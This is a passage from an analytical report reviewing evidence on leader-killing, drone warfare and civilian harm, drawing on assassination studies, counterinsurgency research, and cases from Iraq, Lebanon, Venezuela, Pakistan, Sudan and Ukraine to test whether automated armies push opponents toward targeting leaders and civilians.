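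Attackers have at least four motives, and an attack that fails by the standard of one may succeed by another:

- **Removing the decision-maker.** The attacker hopes that the next leader will want peace. This can work only if the dead leader was the main obstacle to a settlement.
- **Disrupting command.** The attacker wants the enemy's forces to fight worse, perhaps for only a few days.
- **Coercing the survivors.** The attacker wants the next leader to give way for fear of dying too.
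- **Revenge.** The attacker wants to punish someone for past violence, or to satisfy a public that demands it.

A government that kills enemy leaders out of revenge may not care whether the tactic works. In *Leadership Decapitation* (2019), the political scientist Jenna Jordan cites scholars who think Israel's killings of Hamas leaders appealed to the public's sense of justice even though they didn't weaken the group.

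Automation would probably strengthen the first and third motives if losing robots did not sway governments. It might weaken the desire for revenge, because fewer families would lose soldiers.

### Assassins who hit and assassins who missed

Assassins often strike in times of crisis, so if a war ends soon after a president's murder, the crisis may have caused both. *Hit or Miss?*, by the economists Jones and Olken (2009), avoids this problem by comparing leaders who died with leaders who survived by luck. In 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb would probably have killed him, because bad weather had grounded his flight and he had to catch a train. In 1976 a grenade bounced off the chest of Idi Amin, Uganda's dictator, and killed several bystanders.

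Jones and Olken searched three American newspapers for attacks on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, leaving out coups and plots that came to light before anyone acted. They found 298 attempts. In 251 of them the attacker actually used the weapon, and 59 leaders died. They then estimated an equation for these 251 serious attempts:

y = β·SUCCESS + γX + ε

- **y** is the outcome, such as the change in a country's war status from the year before the attack to the year after.
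- **SUCCESS** is 1 if the leader died and 0 if the leader survived.
- **X** stands for other things that matter, such as the weapon. Guns killed the leader in about 30% of attempts and explosives in only 7%.
- **ε** is everything the researchers did not measure.
- **β** is the difference between killing the leader and failing to.

The method is close to an experiment if luck determines whether the leader dies once the attacker has fired. To check this, Jones and Olken compared countries where leaders died with those where they survived on eight measures from the year before the attack, including democracy, war and the leader's age. Only population differed significantly, and one difference in eight could easily arise by chance.

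An autocracy was 13 percentage points more likely to become a democracy if an assassination attempt killed its ruler than if the attempt failed. The gap was 19 points ten years later, but had mostly faded after twenty. Killing a democratic leader made no difference to a country's institutions. This suggests that the weaker side in Gartzke's one-sided war would gain little by killing the leader of a robot-owning democracy, since another politician would take over under the same rules. But the result doesn't settle the question, because a new president can change a war policy without changing the constitution.

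The effects on war depended on how much fighting was already going on.

| Conflict before the attack | Difference if the leader died | How often luck alone would produce such a gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | No clear effect on whether a war began | – |
| 25 to 999 battle deaths a year, since 1946 | 33 points more likely to intensify | 5–13% |
| More than 1,000 battle deaths | 25 points less likely to continue | 8–13% |

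The finding for large wars is the most relevant to the claim. It suggests that killing a leader can help end such a war, but the evidence is weak, and the effect is not statistically significant for the years after the Second World War, when the sample contains few large wars.

About three-quarters of serious attempts to kill leaders failed, and failures seem to have had small effects in the opposite direction from successes. Suppose killing an autocrat raises the chance of democracy by 10 points and a failed attempt lowers it by 3, which gives the 13-point gap. If attempts have a 25% chance of success, the average attempt raises the chance of democracy by only a quarter of a point (0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 3), compared with almost 7 points if they have a 75% chance. Better intelligence and more accurate weapons could therefore make killing leaders much more attractive to an attacker, even if nothing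 changed at the front.

Most of the attackers in this sample were not enemy armies. About 59% acted alone, and only 4% of the attacks took place outside the leader's own country. A nation may respond differently when a foreign air force kills its president, and the successor may find it harder to make peace with the country responsible.

### When states hunt enemy leaders

*Operations Against Enemy Leaders* (Hosmer 2001), a RAND study for the US Air Force, is the broadest review of attacks on leaders by states. It covers 24 cases from the Second World War onwards in which the United States or another power attacked enemy leaders or planned to. The only senior leader the United States had killed in a direct attack was Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto. American fighters shot down his aircraft in 1943 after codebreakers read his itinerary. Fidel Castro, Muammar Gaddafi, Saddam Hussein and others had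 survived.

Hosmer attributes the failures mainly to security measures that hid the leaders' whereabouts. Under threat, leaders moved to bunkers or safe houses in residential areas. American planners also limited their methods for legal, political and humanitarian reasons. Coups sponsored or approved by the United States succeeded only against weakly entrenched governments, in Iran and South Vietnam.

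Attacks also did little to frighten leaders who survived them. Castro, Gaddafi and Saddam kept defying the United States after apparently narrow escapes. Hosmer thinks they trusted their bodyguards and feared they would lose the support that kept them in power if they gave in. Some were also willing to die for their cause.

A successful attack could make matters worse. On 12 July 1993, American helicopters fired on a meeting of Aidid's allies in Mogadishu. Support for Aidid rose sharply, and Somalis became much more eager to kill American troops. The battle that led President Clinton to withdraw US forces took place less than three months later. Hosmer also thinks that a proposed raid on the imperial palace in Tokyo could have delayed Japan's surrender if it had killed Emperor Hirohito, who later decided to end the war.

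Invasion was the only method that reliably removed hostile governments, as in Grenada in 1983 and Panama in 1989. The threat of invasion also worked better than the threat of assassination. Saddam accepted every coalition demand at the 1991 ceasefire talks, apparently because he feared a march on Baghdad. If ground robots make invasion cheaper, as Gartzke expects, strong states may have less need to kill leaders from the air.

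In 2003 the United States tried both methods in the same war. It opened its invasion of Iraq by firing missiles at a house in southern Baghdad because Saddam might be inside (Frey 2003, *When Diplomacy Gives Way to the Dagger and the Vial*). He survived, and on 7 April a bomber dropped four large bombs on the Mansour district after another tip, killing civilians but missing him again. Human Rights Watch later found that all fifty acknowledged American strikes on Iraqi leaders had failed to kill their targets.

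The bombs were accurate, but planners located some of the leaders by their satellite phones, which gave a position only to within about 100 metres. In a city, that area can contain dozens of homes. American soldiers found Saddam hiding near Tikrit in December 2003, and the insurgency continued without him.

These strikes do not fit the idea that attackers turn to leaders when they have no enemy soldiers left to fight. The Iraqi army was still in the field, and the first strike came before the main ground invasion. Planners hoped to end the war quickly and thought they knew where Saddam was.

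### Why researchers disagree about armed groups

Researchers have far more cases to study with armed groups, but the main studies reach opposite conclusions. Jordan's first study, summarised in The Wilson Quarterly's *No Martyr Left Behind* (2010), found that removing leaders was ineffective and could strengthen a group. Her 2019 book reaches a similar conclusion from a much larger data set. In 2012, the political scientists Bryan Price, in *Targeting Top Terrorists*, and Patrick Johnston, in *Does Decapitation Work?*, published results more favourable to the tactic.

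| Study | Cases | Whose removal counts | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan, 2009 | 298 incidents, 96 groups, 1945–2004 | Top and second-tier leaders | Whether the group survived for more than two years | No better than leaving leaders in place |
| Jordan, 2019 | 1,276 incidents, 1970–2016 | Leaders and senior figures | Whether the group ended or became less active | No overall benefit |
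| Price, 2012 | 204 removals, 207 groups, 1970–2008 | Key leaders | How long the group lasted | Groups ended sooner |
| Johnston, 2012 | 118 attempts in 90 campaigns, up to 2003 | Top leaders | What followed a hit compared with a near miss | Governments did better after a hit |

The researchers disagree partly because they count different people. Jordan's second data set has about six times as many removals as Price's, although the periods largely overlap. Many of Jordan's cases involve senior figures who rank below the top leader and are probably easier to replace. Losing the top leader could therefore have a larger effect than her results suggest.

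The researchers also disagree about what counts as success. Price objects that few counterterrorism policies could pass a test that requires a group to collapse within two years, and he compares such a test to judging chemotherapy by its early side effects. His own test would also be of little use to a government that wants fewer attacks next month, because a group can take many years to collapse.

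Jordan's first study also found that 70% of groups that never lost a leader collapsed, a higher share than among groups that lost one. But the government has little time to catch the leader of a group that collapses early. Suppose that each of 100 groups has a 10% chance of collapsing every year, whether or not it loses its leader. After four years, about 34 have collapsed. The government then removes the leaders of half the survivors. After another eight years, 57% of the groups that lost their leaders have collapsed, compared with 79% of the others, which include the 34 that collapsed early. Removing leaders appears to help groups survive, even though it had no effect.

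Price reduces this problem by studying how long each group lasted. International Security's *Leadership Decapitation and the End of Terrorist Groups*, his own summary of the research, reports that a group was more than eight times as likely to end if it lost its leader in its first year. The effect was half as large once a group had existed for ten years, and may have disappeared after about twenty. Groups also became more likely to end when leaders resigned, died naturally or lost their positions in internal disputes. This suggests that much of the damage comes from the difficulty of replacing a leader, however the leader was lost.

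Johnston borrows the method of comparing hits with near misses. He excludes operations in which the leader fled well beforehand, since someone may have tipped the leader off. In an earlier draft, he describes how Russian agents hid explosives in a car due to carry the Chechen leader Dzhokhar Dudayev. A late schedule change put Dudayev in another car, and the driver kept using the first one for weeks without knowing about the explosives.

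*The Effectiveness of Leadership Decapitation in Combating Insurgencies*, Johnston's International Security policy brief, examines 118 government attempts to kill or capture insurgent leaders, 46 of which succeeded. It reports that removing the leader raised the chance of ending the campaign within a year by roughly 25%. Governments were also almost 33% more likely to defeat the insurgents in years when they removed a leader than in years when they tried and failed. On average, insurgents carried out fewer attacks and killed fewer people after losing a leader.

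Johnston's comparison is the most convincing of the four because governments often go after leaders when the course of a war is already changing. But it includes only 46 successes, and later research on civil wars supports only part of his result. According to Peace Science Digest, that research found that removing a rebel leader made a war more likely to end, but not more likely to end in a government victory. Unless the government also won militarily, there was a good chance that the rebels would regroup and fight again.

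Smaller studies suggest how groups change after their leaders are killed. Wilner (2010), in *Targeted Killings in Afghanistan*, found that killing four Taliban leaders lowered the group's morale and the success rate of its attacks. Tankel, Whiteside and colleagues (2021), in *Book Review Roundtable*, discuss how the American air strike that killed Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the founder of al-Qaeda in Iraq, in June 2006 backfired. Whiteside argues that Zarqawi's death rid the group of a controversial foreigner and led it to adopt rules for choosing successors, which helped it grow into the Islamic State.

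Jordan expects groups to survive losing a leader if they have a bureaucracy, popular support, or a religious or separatist ideology that does not depend on the leader. Price disagrees about religion, finding that religious groups were more likely than nationalist ones to end after losing a leader. Both give reasons to doubt that killing leaders would work against a state. A government has a bureaucracy and usually a rule for succession, and Price says it has largely failed against regimes. States, the opponents most likely to have large robot armies, are therefore among the least likely to collapse when a leader dies.

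### What groups do after losing a leader

Killing leaders could also lead to more attacks on civilians. *Leadership Matters* (Abrahms and Mierau, 2017) studied militant groups in Afghanistan and Pakistan, and in Israel, the West Bank and Gaza. It compared the groups' attacks after governments killed a leader with their attacks after failed attempts. When a strike succeeded, the groups shifted their violence from military targets to civilians.

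Abrahms and Mierau think this happens because power passes to lower-ranking members who are less restrained about killing civilians. Abrahms and Potter, in *Explaining Terrorism* (2015), likewise found that in the Middle East and North Africa, groups without centralised leadership were more prone to attack civilians. Their example is the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade, a Palestinian group that turned to terrorism in the early 2000s when pressure on its leaders let junior members do as they wished.

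After its leader is killed, a group can direct a larger share of its attacks at civilians and still attack them less often. Suppose it carried out 100 attacks a year before the killing, 30 of them on civilians. If it now carries out 60 a year and 45% are on civilians, it attacks civilians 27 times. If it carries out 80 with the same share, it attacks civilians 36 times. Whether civilians are safer depends on how much the group's overall activity falls, and Johnston and Jordan disagree about that.

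Newer research also casts doubt on the idea that established leaders restrain their followers. *Older and Wiser* (Logan, Crayne and colleagues, 2025) studied 120 leaders of 77 groups. The researchers expected experienced leaders to choose fewer soft (poorly protected) targets, but the longer a leader had been in charge, the larger the share of the group's attacks aimed at soft targets. The two findings could both be true, because a group under a new leader's firm control differs from a group that nobody controls.

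Even if Abrahms and his co-authors are right, their explanation differs from Gartzke's. Gartzke expects commanders to choose civilian targets because they cannot reach enemy soldiers. In the groups Abrahms studied, commanders lost control of their fighters, who then attacked civilians even though they could still reach soldiers. A robot army would have fewer junior fighters with grudges of their own, so automation might even weaken this link between killing leaders and killing civilians.

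### Beirut in 2024 and Caracas in 2026

In September 2024 Israel attacked the leadership of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, on a scale that none of the older studies covers. Thousands of the group's pagers exploded on 17 September, and many of its radios exploded the next day. On 27 September an air strike on an underground headquarters in Beirut killed Hassan Nasrallah, who had led Hezbollah for 32 years. A week later Israel killed Hashem Safieddine, his expected successor.

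Hezbollah kept firing rockets and chose a new leader, Naim Qassem, within about a month. It had insisted for a year that it would stop only when the war in Gaza did, but in November it accepted a ceasefire while that war continued. The killings failed by Jordan's test of whether the group survives, though the campaign succeeded if its aim was to separate the two wars. The killings may have contributed to that result, but Israel had also invaded southern Lebanon and destroyed many of the group's weapons, and Pape expects coercion to work under those conditions.

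Hezbollah also shows how much can depend on the successor. Nasrallah became leader in 1992 because Israeli helicopters had killed his predecessor, Abbas al-Musawi. A month after the killing, a bomb at the Israeli embassy in Buenos Aires killed more than twenty people, and Israel blamed Hezbollah. Under Nasrallah, the group became far stronger than it had been. In November 2025, a year after the ceasefire, Israel was still targeting the group's commanders and killed its military chief, Haytham Ali Tabatabai.

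On 3 January 2026 the United States removed Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, without killing him. American aircraft struck targets around Caracas while special forces seized Maduro and his wife and took them to New York to face drug charges. No Americans died in the raid, but Cuba said that 32 of its personnel did. The vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over, and most of the government and the military command stayed in place.

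President Trump warned Rodríguez that she could fare worse than Maduro if she did not cooperate. In the following weeks her government released some political prisoners and opened the oil industry further to private companies, as Washington wanted. These concessions are better evidence than anything in Hosmer's cases that removing a leader can coerce the survivors. But American warships were also interfering with Venezuela's oil exports, so fear of another raid was only one source of pressure.

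However, the same government apparatus remained in power. Irregular Warfare Initiative, a website on unconventional conflict, warns that policymakers often mistake removing a leader for achieving their strategic aims, even when the forces that kept the regime in power survive. The raid in Venezuela did well if its aim was cooperation over oil, but it did much less to bring about democracy.

### Better intelligence or fewer soldiers to fight

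Machines had not replaced the enemy's soldiers in any of these cases, so that cannot be why the attackers targeted leaders. Japan had millions of men under arms when American pilots shot down Yamamoto's plane, and Hezbollah had tens of thousands of fighters in 2024. Venezuela's army was also made up of people, as was the force the United States sent to seize the country's president.

In each successful attack, the attacker had good information about where the target would be. American codebreakers knew Yamamoto's route. Russia killed Dudayev with a missile in 1996 while he was using a satellite phone. In Iraq, the United States had accurate bombs but poor information, and it missed its targets fifty times. Israel had both accurate bombs and good information in Beirut, and so did Israel and the United States when they killed Iran's supreme leader in 2026.

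Automation contributed to some of these attacks in another way. A drone can watch a house for days and then fire without putting a pilot at risk. Jordan notes that drones became one of the main American means of killing terrorist leaders because drones seemed accurate and their use did not look like an occupation. By making such attacks easier and less risky for the attacker, automation can encourage them even when the enemy's army consists entirely of people. This is an effect of range and precision, in the terms used earlier for rival explanations.

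The record of assassinations also shows no general rise as armies acquired more machines. Jones and Olken estimate that a national leader's annual chance of being assassinated fell from nearly 1% in the 1910s to below 0.3% by the early 2000s. That estimate mostly reflects killings by domestic assassins, so it is weak evidence of what modern air forces will do.

Attackers might still target leaders more often if they faced machines instead of soldiers. To isolate that effect, researchers would need to compare attackers with equally good intelligence and weapons, some fighting human armies and others fighting machines, but no war so far allows that comparison.

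## Drones in wars with armed groups: Pakistan and Sudan

From 2004 the CIA used armed drones to hunt militants in Pakistan's tribal areas, on the border with Afghanistan. It carried out more than 400 strikes, including 122 in 2010. The drone crews were too far away for the militants to attack, and the United States had no ground troops in the area. Gartzke calls the campaign an early example of one-sided automated combat, which makes it the nearest available test of whether the side without machines starts attacking civilians.

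But the militants still had soldiers to fight. Pakistan's army was operating against some of the groups, and the Haqqani network, which the strikes also targeted, attacked American troops across the border in Afghanistan. Gartzke suggests that drones worked partly because insurgents still had to fight local opponents in traditional ways. The campaign is therefore evidence of, at most, a partial shift towards civilians.

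### More attacks in the cities

Gartzke tested his prediction with the political scientist James Igoe Walsh in *The Drawbacks of Drones* (2022). They compared strikes that killed militants with strikes that killed civilians, and looked at where militants attacked afterwards and what they hit. Walsh reported the results from an earlier draft in *Is Technology the Answer?* (2018). Militant violence increased after strikes that killed militants, especially against "soft" targets in major cities far from the tribal areas. It did not increase after strikes that killed civilians, so public anger over civilian deaths is an unlikely explanation, at least in the short run.

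Walsh thinks the militants were trying to coerce Pakistan's government. Most of the groups could not reach the United States, but they could bomb Pakistani cities. Pakistan was helping the Americans find targets, and if the bombings persuaded it to stop, the drones would become less effective. This fits Gartzke's expectation that a weaker side will attack its enemy's allies.

Walsh also suggests that drone strikes led militant groups to cooperate. American operators often could not tell which group a militant belonged to, so members of groups the United States did not want to fight were also at risk. A 2006 strike aimed at al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri instead killed members of a local group and helped bring about the alliance that became the Pakistani Taliban. Groups that share intelligence and expertise in suicide bombing can attack cities more easily, even when there is no shortage of soldiers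 to attack.

A rise in attacks on soft targets would also not prove that militants had stopped attacking soldiers. The drones may have killed more militants when militants were already preparing more attacks, in which case the strikes did not cause the later violence.

*The Impact of Drone Warfare on Suicide Bombings in Pakistan* addresses this last problem by using the weather and the closure of a drone base to isolate the effect of the strikes. Clouds and rain over North Waziristan, the most heavily bombed tribal district, make drone strikes harder but should not otherwise affect whether someone bombs a distant city. The paper finds that the strikes caused a large, short-run increase in suicide attacks across the country. Clear weather may also make it easier for bombers to travel, which casts some doubt on this result. The result also concerns a method of attack, not attacks on civilians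 specifically, since suicide bombers in Pakistan killed soldiers and police as well.

### Fewer attacks in the tribal areas

Johnston and Sarbahi (2016), in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*, found the opposite closer to the strikes. They compared the seven tribal districts, called agencies, week by week from January 2007 to September 2011, using this equation:

y = α + βx + θ + ε

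- **y** is the amount of terrorism in one agency in one week.
- **x** is the number of drone strikes there that week.
- **α** covers lasting differences between agencies, such as terrain.
- **θ** covers whatever affected all the agencies that week, such as a religious festival.
- **ε** is everything else.
- **β** is the change in terrorism that goes with one more strike.

The method works if a strike happens one week rather than the next by chance. Johnston and Sarbahi argue that this is often the case, because a strike can depend on cloud cover, whether the nearest drone is armed and the work schedules of the officials who must approve it.

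Militants carried out fewer attacks and killed fewer people in weeks with drone strikes. They also killed fewer tribal elders, whom they often suspected of working with the enemy. Johnston and Sarbahi count only militant violence against civilians as terrorism, so their result for the tribal areas directly contradicts the prediction.

Johnston and Sarbahi also checked whether militants had moved, by looking for extra attacks at distances of 25 to 150 kilometres, and found a small decrease instead. But Karachi is more than 900 kilometres from North Waziristan, and Lahore more than 400, so these checks could not detect a shift to either city. Wali Aslam, in a report for the Remote Control Project, describes militants escaping the drones by moving to Punjab and Balochistan, as well as to Kurram, another tribal agency. Johnston and Sarbahi also do not claim that the effect lasted beyond the week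 of the strike. Their data would not distinguish a group that the strike had subdued from one that hid for a week and bombed a market a month later.

Mir and Moore (2019), in *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, examined the whole American drone programme instead of single strikes. They compared parts of the tribal areas where the drones could fly with parts where they could not, over time. In the area it covered, the programme reduced insurgent attacks by about 9 to 13 a month, from about 21 a month the year before, and casualties by 51 to 86 a month, from about 100.

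The missiles did too little damage to explain the whole drop, and Mir and Moore attribute much of it to fear of being targeted. In earlier research, Mir described leaders who gave up their communication devices, stopped going to meetings and lost contact with their fighters for months.

If fear of drones reduces militant attacks even in weeks without strikes, comparing weeks with and without strikes will miss most of its effect. Suppose militants carry out five attacks a week before the programme. Constant surveillance cuts this to three, and a strike cuts it to two for that week. The comparison shows a drop of one attack, although the programme prevents two attacks in a week without a strike and three in a week with one.

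Mir and Moore's result suggests that a weaker side facing machines may carry out fewer attacks of every kind because it is busy hiding, a response that Gartzke's argument largely leaves out. But this would protect civilians only in areas the drones could watch, and only while they kept flying.

### When drones killed a leader

*The Wane of Command* (Rigterink, 2020) compared drone strikes that killed militant leaders with strikes that missed them, for thirteen groups between 2004 and 2015. News reports described 137 strikes on named "leaders", but an independent Stanford University project recognised the targets as leaders in only 45. Fifteen of those 45 strikes killed their target.

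Groups that lost a leader carried out more attacks than groups whose leader escaped. The increase was statistically significant in three of the next six months, at 48% in the second, 70% in the third and 53% in the sixth. Groups whose leader escaped averaged seven attacks a month, so a 70% increase means about five more.

Most of these extra attacks took place outside Pakistan and Afghanistan. Rigterink counted attacks by al-Qaeda's branches in Iraq, Yemen, North Africa and elsewhere as al-Qaeda attacks. Al-Qaeda's core and its South Asian branch carried out only 44 of the 1,849 attacks counted this way. When Rigterink left out the other branches, the effect disappeared. The argument for including them is that al-Qaeda's leaders in Pakistan were at least trying to control them, but the main result is doubtful if those leaders had little influence in Iraq or Yemen.

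The study gives little support to the idea that militants switched from attacking soldiers to attacking civilians. Attacks on private targets rose after a leader's death, but so did attacks on military targets. The separate category of civilian targets is little help in testing this, because it includes more than 99% of the attacks in the data.

Abrahms and Mierau had found such a switch in an earlier study of the same region, but they had to treat all the groups in Afghanistan and Pakistan as one. Drones also became better at killing leaders over time. In Rigterink's data, the misses date from 2010 on average and the hits from 2012. If militants were attacking civilians more often by 2012 for some other reason, the increase would wrongly appear to result from their leaders' deaths. Rigterink avoids this problem by comparing groups within the same month.

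Like Abrahms and Mierau, Rigterink mainly blames new leaders' weaker control over their fighters. After a leader's death, groups were more likely to split and fight among themselves, and they carried out more attacks that nobody claimed. Groups may also have wanted to show strength or take revenge, which would fit the increase in claimed attacks and attacks on soldiers. Both explanations can hold even when there are enemy soldiers to attack.

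### How all of these results could be true

The studies measured different things, as the table shows.

| Study | Comparison | Where the attacks happened | Time span | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston and Sarbahi | Weeks with more or fewer strikes | Tribal areas and up to 150 km away | Same week | Fewer, less deadly attacks |
| Mir and Moore | Areas with and without drones | Tribal areas | Months | 9–13 fewer attacks a month |
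| Gartzke and Walsh | Strikes that killed militants or civilians | Pakistan, including its cities | After strikes | More attacks, especially on soft urban targets |
| Rigterink | Leaders killed or missed | Worldwide | Six months | More attacks after a leader's death |

Drones may have reduced violence in the tribal areas while pushing some of it into the cities. Rigterink's result is also compatible with a campaign that reduced violence overall, because even a missed strike may frighten a group. Together, the studies are stronger evidence that militants changed where they attacked than that they switched from soldiers to civilians.

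Pakistan may also be unusual. Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2022), in *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?*, found that armed drone programmes in eighteen countries were associated with significantly less terrorism. But governments with drones usually have soldiers fighting the same groups, so the finding is better evidence about adding drones to an army than about replacing soldiers with them.

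American drones also killed Pakistani civilians, though estimates of how many vary widely. One well-known study put civilians at 32% of the dead between 2004 and 2010, while another, based on Pakistani media, counted more than 26 militants for each confirmed civilian. The number of civilians killed also depended on the rules for using drones. *Double Standards* (2021) finds that strikes killed about 12 fewer civilians a month once the United States required "near certainty" that a strike would not kill any. The drop began about two years before President Obama announced the rule, and interviews with officials suggest that they were already applying it.

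### Sudan's war before and after drones

In Sudan, both sides have drones but still fight with large numbers of people. The war began in April 2023 between the army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that grew out of the Janjaweed militias of Darfur. The army has used Iranian and Turkish drones, and the RSF has used Chinese-made ones. Investigators have traced some of the RSF's Chinese weapons to the United Arab Emirates, which denies arming the group.

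The UN human rights office documented 3,384 civilian deaths in the first half of 2025 and attributed about 70% of them to artillery, air strikes and drones combined. For January to April 2026, it attributed at least 880 civilian deaths to drones alone, more than 80% of the civilian deaths it recorded in the fighting.

The drones' share of civilian deaths appears to have grown partly because other kinds of killing declined, so these figures do not mean that drones made the war deadlier for civilians. The office recorded 564 deaths a month in the first half of 2025. If the 880 deaths from drones were more than 80% of the total, it recorded fewer than 1,100 in those four months, or under 275 a month. Both counts miss many deaths.

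Some drone targets had an obvious military use. In May 2025 the RSF attacked dual-use targets in Port Sudan, the army's wartime seat of government, including fuel depots and the airport. Other strikes are much harder to explain in military terms. In September 2025 a drone killed more than 70 people at a mosque in El Fasher, a city in Darfur that the RSF was besieging. On 4 December 2025, strikes in the town of Kalogi hit a kindergarten and then the hospital treating the wounded. The World Health Organization reported that 114 people were killed, including 63 children. The army's aircraft and drones have also struck crowded markets in territory held by the RSF.

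Neither side admits to targeting civilians, but repeated strikes are stronger evidence of intent than a single strike. In Kalogi, the attackers kept firing while rescuers were moving the wounded, which makes it much less likely that they mistook a kindergarten for a barracks.

Both sides were already attacking civilians before they had many drones. In 2023 the RSF and allied militias killed between 10,000 and 15,000 people in the Darfur city of El Geneina, according to an estimate cited by UN experts. Many of the victims were Masalit, an ethnic group that the attackers singled out. Twenty years earlier, Janjaweed fighters had burned villages in Darfur while the army dropped crude bombs on the villages from cargo planes.

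Drones did not replace this kind of violence either. The RSF had been using drones in El Fasher for months when it captured the city in October 2025, yet its fighters still carried out massacres on the ground. The UN human rights office later put the death toll at more than 6,000 over three days, several times the number of deaths it attributed to drones in the first four months of 2026.

Drones clearly extended the RSF's reach. It had no air force comparable to the army's, and the north and east of the country had largely escaped the fighting until its drones began hitting them. Port Sudan is hundreds of kilometres from the places where the RSF had troops. The attack there came only weeks after the army had driven the RSF out of Khartoum, so desperation may also have contributed. The RSF was still fighting the army in Darfur and Kordofan, so a lack of enemy soldiers to fight cannot explain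 the attack.

Sudan's rainy season could provide a better test. Flooded roads slow the ground armies for several months a year, while drones can keep flying. If drone attacks on civilians rose when the armies lost contact and fell when ground fighting resumed, that would support the claim. Researchers would first have to separate this effect from changes in the supply of drones.

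## Ukraine: the most automated front so far

Sudan's armies added drones to a war they still fight mainly with people. In Ukraine, drones have emptied much of the front line of soldiers, which makes the war there the closest any war between states has come to Gartzke's automated battlefield. But Russia was already besieging and bombing cities before drones came to dominate the front.

### How far machines have replaced soldiers

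Both sides fought the first years of the war with armoured columns, artillery barrages and trenches, and drones did not saturate the front until 2025, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe. An essay from the Hoover Institution reports that Ukraine was using 9,000 drones a day by mid-2026, and describes a zone 20 to 50 kilometres deep in which drones can kill almost anything that moves. Fewer than 200 soldiers typically hold a square kilometre of the active front, and only 10 to 30 of them are infantry on the line.

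Most estimates of drone damage come from the armies that use drones. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in January 2026 that drones accounted for more than 80% of the enemy targets Ukraine destroyed. A year earlier, researchers at RUSI, a British defence institute, had attributed 60–70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment to small drones. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) cites reports that drones cause half of Russia's T-90 tank losses. Ukrainian commanders have said that drones cause about 70% of deaths and injuries among soldiers.

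In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, without sending any soldiers onto the battlefield. Dozens of machines took part (Severini 2026, *War by Other Means*). Ground vehicles with machine guns and drones with grenades and rifles overran the positions, cleared mines and set up a defence. In July 2025 another brigade said that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots with no Ukrainian infantry present. Both were small battles in which only the Ukrainian side was automated, and at Lyptsi Ukrainian soldiers steered the machines from a distance.

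Soldiers still die in enormous numbers. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that up to 325,000 Russian and 100,000 to 140,000 Ukrainian soldiers had died by the end of 2025. It put Russian dead and wounded in 2025 at about 415,000, or nearly 35,000 a month. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said his forces had killed 35,000 Russians in December 2025 alone and he wanted to reach 50,000 a month. His figure is probably too high, because it counts only deaths but about equals the think tank's monthly average for dead and wounded together. But his target shows that Ukraine is using its machines to kill Russian soldiers faster than Russia can replace them, which it can do because Russia keeps sending people to the front.

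Both sides also hunt drone crews, as Kallenborn predicted. Ukraine rewards its units for confirmed hits with points they can spend on equipment. By late 2025, killing a drone operator earned 25 points and killing an infantryman 12. Russia's special unit Rubikon pursues Ukrainian drone crews and attacks supply routes.

### Civilian casualties since 2022

UN monitors have counted civilian casualties throughout the invasion. The 2022 figures below come from *Last year was Ukraine's deadliest for civilians since 2022, UN says*. The figures for 2023 to 2025 come from the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Four years since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine* (2026), and the latest figures come from its *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026).

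| Period | Killed | Injured | Killed per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, from 24 February | 8,423 | 12,670 | about 825 |
| 2023 | 1,974 | 6,651 | 165 |
| 2024 | 2,088 | 9,138 | 174 |
| 2025 | 2,526 | 12,162 | 211 |
| January to October 2026 | 2,957 | 17,218 | 296 |

The monitors recorded nearly three times as many civilian deaths in 2022 as in 2026. Global Issues' *Ukraine* (2026), a reprint from the UN's news service, describes 2026 as the worst year of the invasion for civilians, which is wrong for deaths. The monitors also missed more deaths in 2022, especially in Mariupol, which Russian forces besieged for almost three months. Human Rights Watch and two partner organisations later estimated that about 8,000 more people died there within a year than would have died in peacetime.

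But the toll has risen every year since 2023. The monitors recorded 448 civilian deaths in July 2026, the most in any month since April 2022, according to the Ukraine Evidence Hub (2026).

The next table divides the dead and injured by weapon. "Everything else" is mainly artillery, rockets and bombs dropped by aircraft.

| Period | Missiles and long-range drones | Short-range drones | Everything else |
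|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3,100 (28%) | 1,754 (16%) | 6,372 (57%) |
| 2025 | 5,137 (35%) | 3,875 (26%) | 5,676 (39%) |
| October 2026 | 1,285 (55%) | 448 (19%) | 620 (26%) |

Missiles and drones account for the whole increase in 2025, since casualties from other weapons fell by about 700. Near the front, drones have partly replaced artillery. In February 2024, artillery, rockets and aerial bombs in communities near the front still caused 73% of civilian casualties, according to that month's edition of *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2024). Some of the people drones now hit might otherwise have been hit by shells.

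Crewed aircraft are also still in use. Glide bombs, which Russian pilots release from well behind the front, killed 92 civilians in October 2026, a quarter of civilian deaths that month. On 2 November, several bombs hit a school in Komyshuvakha, in the south-east, where people had gathered to collect aid. Ukrainian authorities reported 72 deaths, and the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks* (2026) confirmed that dozens of the dead were civilians.

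### Drones over Kherson

The clearest evidence of deliberate attacks on civilians comes from Kherson. Ukraine retook the city in November 2022, and the Dnipro river has separated the two armies there since. Russian crews on the left bank fly small drones across the river. Many are FPV (first-person-view) drones, which show the pilot live video from an onboard camera.

The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine found in *Deadly Drones* (2025) that short-range drones caused very few civilian casualties in the country in 2022. The number grew gradually, doubled in July 2024 and kept rising. By the end of April 2025 these drones had killed at least 395 civilians and injured 2,635. About 55% of these casualties were in Kherson region. Russian attacks on Ukrainian-held territory caused 89% of the national total.

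The pilots could usually see whom they were attacking. Some followed buses along their normal routes and dropped explosives through the roof vents. In October 2024 a 68-year-old man driving home with vegetables noticed a drone behind him and got out. He pulled at his grey hair to show his age and raised his hands to show that he was unarmed, but the pilot dropped an explosive on him. Drones also attacked ambulances and rescuers at least 29 times.

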